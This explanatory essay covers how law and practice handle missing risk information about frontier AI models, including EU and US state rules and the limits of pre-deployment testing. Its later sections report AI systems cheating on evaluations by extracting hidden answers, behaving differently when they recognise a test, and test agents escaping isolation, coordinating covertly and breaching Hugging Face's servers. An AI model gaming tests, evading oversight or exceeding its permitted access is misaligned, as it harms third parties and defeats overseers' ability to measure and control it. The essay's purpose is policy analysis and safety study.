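Adding a second, independent argument reduces the risk more than getting a more impressive number from the first. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong and share no assumptions, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. The study that Mangano co-wrote follows this approach. It argues that tiny black holes would decay, and that any that didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge. The evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars is needed only if both arguments fail. Ord and colleagues praised this structure but thought the LHC still needed further analysis. In practice, arguments from the same field often share assumptions, so the improvement is smaller than the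 multiplication suggests.

The possibility that a risk estimate is wrong can matter a great deal when the estimated risk is tiny, but it matters little for ordinary risks. If a study puts the chance of an accident at 10 percent, a small chance that the study is wrong barely changes the estimate. But suppose a company's engineers calculate a one in a million chance that a new product is hazardous, and there is a 4 percent chance that they have misunderstood the product. If they have, the chance of a hazard is 50 percent. The overall chance is then about 2 percent, and the company should test the product or withhold it.

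### When does describing the worst case help?

A worst-case description is useful when a decision-maker would otherwise count a harm as zero or nearly zero, as the Corps did with large spills in Galveston Bay. Vivid examples can also get people to act. Sunstein writes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people are far more likely to protect themselves if someone reminds them of real cases where things went wrong.

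The same vividness can mislead. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when a risk triggers strong emotions, people tend to ignore how unlikely it is. He cites experiments about electric shocks and arsenic, and public reactions to anthrax and abandoned waste dumps. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, he and the economist Richard Zeckhauser report that people may pay nearly the same amount to remove either of two dreadful risks, even when one is 20 times as likely as the other.

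The probabilities of harm in the product example, 2 percent and 0.1 percent, also differ by a factor of 20. Based on average outcomes, the company should withhold the untested product in the first case and release it in the second. A manager who imagines the disaster and ignores its probability will treat the two cases alike, and so will follow maximin without having chosen it.

This research gives some support to CEQ's complaint that worst-case analysis was sensational. Even stating the probability of the worst case, a requirement CEQ dropped in 1986, may not calm an alarmed reader, because people can know the odds and still neglect them. It would help to include milder outcomes, as CEQ advised in 1981, and to explain what could go wrong if the agency refuses the proposal.

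An analyst can also say how likely the disaster would have to be to change the decision, which for the product is 1 percent. An official who has just read about a ruined bay or a case of cancer can then ask whether the true chance is above or below that figure. This is often easier than estimating the chance itself, and it can help even when nobody can offer a reliable estimate, as with the Oregon herbicides.

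## Which laws make AI developers look for missing risk information?

Suppose an AI company plans to release a new model next month. It has spent a week asking the model questions about laboratory work but still doesn't know whether the model could guide an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus. It could learn more from a four-month, $3 million trial in which untrained volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with the model's help and some without. The missing result is incomplete information, like the survival data for the engineered microbe.

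An agency writing an EIS under CEQ's rule would have had to ask whether the result was essential and whether the cost of obtaining it was exorbitant. The company doesn't have to ask either question, because NEPA doesn't ordinarily apply to the release of a private company's model. The laws that do apply work differently.

### Why NEPA does not reach a model release

NEPA covers major federal actions, and a company can put a model online without a federal permit. Since the 2023 amendments, an action qualifies as a major federal action only if the agency finds it subject to "substantial Federal control and responsibility". The amendments also exclude private projects with little or no federal funding. Even before then, the American contribution to the Large Hadron Collider was too small to make the project a major federal action.

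Even if a release were a federal action, NEPA would be a poor fit, because it covers environmental effects. In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), people living near the Three Mile Island plant argued that restarting a reactor would damage their mental health, because they feared another accident. The Supreme Court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not have to consider this damage, because it would come from living with a risk, not from a change in the physical environment. Thefts from bank accounts committed with a model's help would be even less related to the environment. A virus released with a model's help would be closer to NEPA's subject, but an agency could use the Third Circuit's reasoning about Oyster Creek to argue that the attacker, not the release of the model, caused the harm.

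NEPA applies to parts of the AI industry. A data centre that needs a federal permit or stands on federal land may need an EA or an EIS. That review would cover the centre's water use, power supply and noise, but not what the models trained there can do.

### The laws that do apply

The EU has the most demanding rules on testing. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

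Article 55, which contains the main duties, is only a few sentences long. The European Commission therefore published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how developers can comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's chapter on safety and security "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test their models. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that a company may show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

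Three states had passed comparable laws by December 2026, but Congress had not. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it, and the amendments replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois became the third state when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

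MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) reports that most of the Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that audits start in 2028. But the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also delays a large developer's duty to write and follow a safety framework until 1 January 2028. This delay should matter little in practice, because the same companies already need a framework in California.

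The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The duties concern "catastrophic risk". California and Illinois define this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. One listed route to such an incident is "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon, the kind of risk the virus question concerns.

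The definition has the same weakness as CEQ's 1986 rule, though. A developer that doesn't know whether a risk is material could argue that it has no catastrophic risk to assess. I think this reading is wrong, because the developer's framework must also cover how it finds out whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and "could" includes dangers that nobody has confirmed.

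These state laws may not survive in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome" (Babwah Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). A federal bill could also override them. Its Democratic sponsor was still rewriting it in November 2026, and her new version would override only less strict state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

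### Must the company run the trial?

The AI Act is the only one of these statutes that clearly requires developers to test their models. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to evaluate their models using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful, and the developer must keep a record of it.

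Article 55 has no exception for expensive or slow tests, so the company couldn't refuse the trial just because of its $3 million cost. But it doesn't name any particular test. Its reference to standardised protocols helps least with a new danger, because researchers may not have agreed yet on how to measure it.

The Code is more specific. It lists trials with human volunteers among the methods a developer might use, alongside question sets, practical tasks and simulations, but it doesn't require every method for every model. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need methods that are at least state of the art "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. The company didn't rule out the risk with its week of questions, so to avoid the trial it would have to argue that those questions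 were already state of the art, or find another advanced method that was quicker.

Signatories must also work hard at elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model may fail a task because the testers gave it too little time or poor tools, and a hostile user might supply better ones. Without an elicitation requirement, a company could meet a duty to test by running weak tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's appendix as requiring methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and that match what likely misusers could do. Testers might give the model more computing time, connect it to software tools, or train it further on the task.

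METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template to help developers draft the framework that the Code requires. The template includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and "trigger points" during development at which the developer runs a light or a full evaluation. Open-ended testing can find dangers that nobody thought to list. Testing during development also helps with the timing problem that Judge Wright described in the breeder case. The company could have started a four-month trial on an earlier version of the model and had the results before the launch date.

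California relies on a document that the developer writes. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors.

SB 53 requires a developer to have an approach to assessing dangerous capabilities but doesn't specify how good it must be. A company must run a trial with volunteers before each release if it promises one in its framework, but if it promises only written questions, those are enough. At least on a literal reading, a company can also meet the requirement to describe its use of outside assessors by describing an approach in which it seldom uses them.

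This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise little. The company can also change its promises, and nothing in the text requires it to wait for anyone's approval. After a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could apparently drop the trial from its framework, release the model the next day and publish both documents three weeks later.

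The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and this seems fair. New York and Illinois use the same approach. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks (Davis Polk, 2026).

### Must it admit what it doesn't know?

Under the Code, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. In the report, the developer must explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, justify the decision to proceed, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is more than CEQ required in 1986, when an agency had to explain why missing information mattered but not what would change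 its mind.

The public sees much less of this, because signatories publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still keep technical documents for the Commission. These documents must cover its evaluation methods and results, and how it identifies the model's limitations.

In California, much more of the disclosure is public. Before or when it deploys a new model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Illinois also requires these summaries to be machine-readable. Unlike CEQ's rule, neither state's law expressly requires the developer to disclose what it couldn't find out.

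The closest substitute is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company wrote "our tests show that the model can't help anyone grow a virus", it would probably break this rule, because the tests didn't show that. "Our tests found no evidence of substantial help" would be true, but many readers would think it meant the same thing. The law also protects statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

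The timing of these reports limits their use. The Washington Department of Game could dispute the Forest Service's deer estimate because it saw a draft two years before the decision. A virologist who reads the company's report on launch day can object only after the model is available.

Releasing a model to a small group first doesn't necessarily avoid the reporting duty. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June 2026. In California and Illinois, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it (Illinois adds research). A bank that uses a model to find weaknesses in its own software is a user, so a limited release like this would probably need a report. This is helpful because the first public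 evidence would appear while few people have the model.

California and Illinois laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send a state agency a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

### What if the tests leave the matter open?

Of these documents, only the Code deals substantively with missing risk information. A signatory must decide in advance what level of each systemic risk it would accept, then leave a safety margin in case its assessment is wrong. The margin must account for weak elicitation, safeguard failures, and improvements in the model after testing. The signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable with the margin included. Otherwise it must add safeguards, reassess the model, or restrict or withhold it.

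Suppose the company has decided that it could not accept a model that doubles a novice's chance of growing the virus, an increase of 100 percent. Its written questions suggest an increase of about 60 percent. That is below the limit, but if such tests have sometimes been wrong by 50 percentage points, a proper margin for error puts the model above it. The company must then add safeguards, hold the model back, or run the trial in the hope of a lower and more reliable figure. Under this system, a poor test puts the developer at a disadvantage, as a poor study does under the EU's Habitats Directive.

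The Code treats a missing independent evaluation the same way. Signatories normally need qualified independent evaluators as well as their own. A company that searches and can't find any may proceed without them, but it has to count their absence as additional uncertainty.

Still, the company chooses the limit and proposes the margin. An early template from METR refers to "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty", and METR says developers can customise the wording. One developer might consider a margin of 50 points appropriate, while another might choose 10. Under the Habitats Directive, an authority decides whether reasonable doubt remains. Here, the developer decides first and the AI Office can disagree later.

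Under Article 55, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a company that hasn't signed the Code must still "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The word "possible" surely covers the virus, but Article 55 sets no standard for how far the company must reduce a risk. The company might add a filter that blocks questions about viruses and claim to have complied, without ever learning how much help the unfiltered model could give.

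The three state laws have no rule for an unresolved test. A developer must describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", and it can then deploy. This is similar to Justice Stevens's description of NEPA, under which an agency could approve the loss of every deer in the valley as long as it had studied the matter first. The state laws require less investigation than NEPA does.

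New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Amendments later removed the prohibition. It might not have settled the virus case anyway, because someone would have had to decide whether an unknown risk is unreasonable.

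A state can still enforce a stricter rule if the developer adopts one. Some companies promise to treat a model as dangerous when their tests can't show that it is safe. Once a company puts such a promise in its framework, breaking it violates state law.

### Who checks?

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information about these models, obtain access to evaluate them, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate matters most for missing information, since the Commission could pay experts to run a trial that the company had skipped. It would usually do so after release, because the Act doesn't make developers wait for approval. By December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months.

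State attorneys general bring the main enforcement cases. An Illinois court can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the company had promised the $3 million trial and skipped it, the penalty for a first violation would be at most a third of the trial's cost, though bad publicity might hurt the company more. The EU's maximum fine for a company with revenue of $10 billion would be $300 million.

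Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad rulemaking and enforcement authority for New York's Department of Financial Services, while MultiState reports that only attorneys general enforce the three laws. The text of the Illinois law shows how both accounts could be partly right. Only the attorney general can sue over the safety duties, but the state's emergency management agency can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of its ownership and contacts. In New York, the department's rulemaking power may matter more than its enforcement power. If it covers the contents of safety reports, the department could require developers to list the questions their tests left open, without new legislation.

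Illinois expressly rules out private lawsuits under its Act, whereas NEPA depends on lawsuits by outsiders. A neighbour who feared the engineered microbe could ask a judge whether the agency should have studied it, but a virologist who thinks the company should have run its trial can only write to the attorney general.

Employees are better placed to notice missing information than outsiders to NEPA's process were, because they may know which tests the company skipped. The California and Illinois laws protect staff who work on these risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger" or a violation of the law itself. The first ground suits employees who know of a danger, so those who know only that nobody checked for one would do better to report a violation, if the company's framework had promised the check.

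Illinois also requires an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor examines the developer's "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which means the duties to write a framework, follow it and publish reports. The auditor doesn't have to test a model. If a framework committed the developer to only a week of written questions, and the developer asked them, the auditor would have no violation to report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) therefore overstates the requirement when it calls these "independent third-party safety audits of frontier AI models".

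Within that limit, the audit is quite well designed. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, must explain any material departure from the rules, and has to assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. This audit should catch a company that quietly skips a test it promised to run. California's legislature left audits out of SB 53, although an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed had included them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

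### What companies have agreed to without a law

Governments do some of the most useful testing under voluntary agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under such agreements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The UK's AI Security Institute has similar access, and the two bodies tested some models together later in 2024.

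Government testers can sometimes supply facts that a company can't get at a reasonable price. For example, officials who work on biological weapons may know which steps most amateurs fail at. This information is often secret, so a company could hardly get it on its own. The officials could tell the company whether its model helps with those steps without saying what the steps are.

But the company decides whether to hand over the model and how long the testers get. If they report after two weeks that they can't settle the virus question, neither body can order the four-month trial or stop the release.

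President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that provides for a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, any of which can decline a review, each called the order an important step, according to Fortune.

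On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, though Trump described it as "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval.

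An external auditor under the accord could be useful in the same way as one in Illinois, and more than a year sooner. It would also have the same limit if it checked only whether a company had followed its own procedures. But the accord could lead to other duties, because a company that falsely tells the public it follows the accord may have made the kind of misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk that SB 53 prohibits.

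| Regime | Must the developer disclose what it doesn't know? | Must it run tests? | What if tests can't settle the matter? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Partly, in technical documents for the Commission | Yes, reflecting the state of the art | It must mitigate possible systemic risks, but the Act doesn't say how far | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Yes, in a report to the AI Office | Yes, with strong elicitation | It must add a safety margin and proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | The AI Office, and normally outside evaluators |
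| California SB 53 | Not expressly, but it may not mislead | As its own framework promises | It follows its own framework | The attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California | As its own framework promises | It follows its own framework | The attorney general and the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audits from 2028 | Much as in California | As its own framework promises | It follows its own framework | The attorney general, the emergency management agency and a yearly auditor of compliance |
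| CAISI and UK AI Security Institute agreements | To government testers, as agreed | No, but it lets the government test | The developer decides | Government testers, who can't block a release |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Only if it accepts a review | No | The developer decides | Federal reviewers, if the developer agrees |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No legal duty | No legal duty | The developer decides | An external auditor, with no legal penalty |

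## What can pre-deployment testing not find out?

The company in the virus example could learn more about its model by paying for the four-month trial, but it could not learn from any trial what people will do with the model once someone has built better tools for it. Testing before release leaves both kinds of gap, and it can also cause harm.

### How a capability assessment runs

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, describes how the group's members look for dangerous capabilities.

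Testers start with a threat scenario, which they usually write with outside experts. It describes who might misuse the model, what that person already knows and where they would normally get stuck. In the virus example, the attacker is an untrained person who can ask the model anything but has to do the laboratory work alone.

Testers can't ask anyone to grow a dangerous virus, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer but require the same skills. The quickest method takes days and compares the model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. A more thorough method takes between a few days and a couple of weeks and tests a "bottleneck", a skill that experts think most attackers lack.

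During elicitation, testers give the model better tools and more computing time, and may also use a version that refuses less.

The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold. For example, if a novice using the model still performs far below an expert on the key tasks, the developer may conclude that the bottleneck remains. The Forum regards this comparison as one of the hardest parts, because it requires turning a test score into a judgement about danger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" capability for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but none as "High" for AI self-improvement.

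Some developers also run trials with volunteers, like the one in the virus example. These trials measure uplift, the difference in success between people with the model and people without it. The Forum calls these studies "extremely resource intensive" and suggests running them from time to time instead of for every model.

An assessment can go wrong before testing begins if the experts pick the wrong bottleneck. They might pass a model because it is poor at inventing new threats, even though it could help with an old one. Testers also tend to examine one model at a time, but an attacker could use a second model for tasks the first does badly.

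### Volunteers in a laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a safe stand-in for the virus. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 randomly chosen participants could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

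The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

This result is less reassuring than it looks because very few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with the models and 19 percent without. They estimate that, with only nine successes in total, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 900 people, six times as many as took part, to raise that chance to 90 percent.

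The volunteers with models did better on four of the five tasks. At keeping human cells alive, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

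In the earlier example, the company could not accept a model that doubled a novice's chance of growing the virus. Even this trial would not have shown whether the model reached that limit, because the interval includes values above and below it.

It is also unclear whether the trial understates or overstates what a real attacker could do. About 40 percent of the volunteers with models never uploaded an image to one, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might use the models better and keep going for longer than eight weeks, but would also have to find a laboratory and the right materials, which the study provided.

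The result also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and the researchers added both. The paper appeared six months after the last session, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case at the frontier. How much the latest models would help a novice is still incomplete information, because researchers know how to run the experiment. But each result describes models that developers have already replaced.

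### Three answers from one test

The evaluator METR measures how long a task a model can handle. It finds out how long various software tasks take a skilled person, then records how often the model succeeds at tasks of different lengths. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model works.

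In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts.

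| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the problem to a bathroom scale that shows 130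 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots.

METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores. The inference is sensible, but a trend is of little use for spotting a model that departs from it, and the scores came from OpenAI, the company being evaluated. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

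This too is incomplete information, because better tasks would help. But those tasks become more expensive as models improve. To test for a horizon of 270 hours, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person nearly seven working weeks, and it would have to pay people to do them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. This is mainly a problem when testing behaviour, such as whether an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) respects a warning. It could also distort a capability test if the model deliberately did badly.

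In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models not to act covertly. The models improved, but the researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests of whether they behave as intended.

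Evaluation awareness seems to be spreading. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is watching. In a test of whether agents respect warnings, the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

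The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the genuine warning for a trick. In a separate experiment, telling the models what the test was for made a significant difference, but telling them only that they were in a test did not. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real situations only approximately.

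A small experiment with an Anthropic model had the opposite result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at one task, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 percent against 53). The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

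The two findings may be compatible, since the added sentence told Fable 5.2 both that it was taking a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. But a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding or subtracting a fixed amount if the error can go in either direction and varies more than threefold between six models from one company. Test scores can still help rank models. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI reports that models with better scores also tended to do better in real use.

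Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap because they had records of real use, which a developer doesn't have for an unreleased model. The developer can estimate the gap from an earlier model or watch its own staff use the new one, but neither is a close substitute for public use. Newer models may also detect that a test environment is artificial when earlier models did not.

The hardest case is a model that misbehaves only when it is confident it is not being tested. Its test results could be identical to a safe model's, and no current behavioural test reliably distinguishes the two. For now, whether a model behaves this way is unavailable information. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry more that they had learned to avoid detection.

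### Better tools and more users

A model can become more capable after its release without being changed, because people find better ways to prompt it and build software around it, often quickly. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model may fail a bottleneck test with today's tools and pass the same test with tools released later. Testers can leave a margin for such gains or give their results an expiry date, but they can't test the model with tools that don't exist yet.

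Other effects appear only when a large number of people use a model. Suppose a dangerous failure happens once in a million conversations. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it, but 100 million users having one conversation each would produce about 100 failures. More testing helps up to a point. After three million conversations without a failure, testers could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in a million.

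Pre-deployment testing can give confidence only about the kinds of conversation the testers thought to include. Outside those, results depend on which businesses adopt the model, what permissions they give it and which other models it interacts with. Many of those businesses haven't decided yet, so this information is unavailable at the time of testing.

### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. It ran the agents in closed-off computer environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

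The agents got round both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

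The design of the test contributed to the attack because some tasks were unintentionally impossible and the agents rarely gave up. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI attributes the attack largely to agents looking for solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. Most already had the correct answer, so the attack did not raise their scores, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it.

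Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face bore much of the harm, although it had no part in the test and had not agreed to its risks.

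OpenAI had some warning. In late May, a team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but they advised that it didn't need to stop. The agents caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. It didn't detect suspicious activity again until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs. OpenAI had much of the missing information in its records, but the people running the security response didn't know what it meant.

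Testers learn less about a model's dangerous capabilities if they leave every safeguard on, but switching any off makes the test riskier. OpenAI had switched some off to learn more about what the model could do, though it believes that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the attack. The risk also grows with the capability being measured, since a weak model can do little damage even in a poorly sealed environment. The expected damage from a test like this one must be subtracted from the test's value, whereas the product example assumed that testing was harmless.

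The incident also revealed a weakness in testing agents one at a time. METR found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone, and OpenAI came to a similar view. Testing one agent in isolation would therefore have underestimated what many copies could do together.

The facts were hard to establish even afterwards. The METR and Redwood investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

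The model that drove most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a duty to test before release would not have covered it. A review timed for the launch date would have come too late to help Hugging Face.

### Which gaps would more money or time close?

More money would make human trials more precise but not much faster, because cells take as long to grow for 900 volunteers as for 153. A developer that starts a trial on an early version of its model then has to show that the finished version is not much more capable, and the Frontier Model Forum says the methods for checking this are not yet reliable. The money may be better spent on an occasional large trial to see which scores on cheap written tests correlate with success in the laboratory. A company could then learn more about its next model from those tests, even if it had only a week.

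A developer could also spend money on sounder tests, closer monitoring and better isolation. To make tests sounder, it could check in advance whether a task has a solution, which is tedious but might have removed one cause of the July attack.

Other gaps depend on how much access testers have. METR says that without deep access to the developer's internal systems, outsiders can't confirm whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo plans to put six people inside the company for four months and to publish the questions it couldn't assess along with its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.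 OpenAI can also ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Delaying a release gives testers time to finish a trial. It helps much less in finding out what will happen once the model has better tools or millions of users, because most of that information comes from people using the model. A limited release can provide some of it with less risk than a full release.

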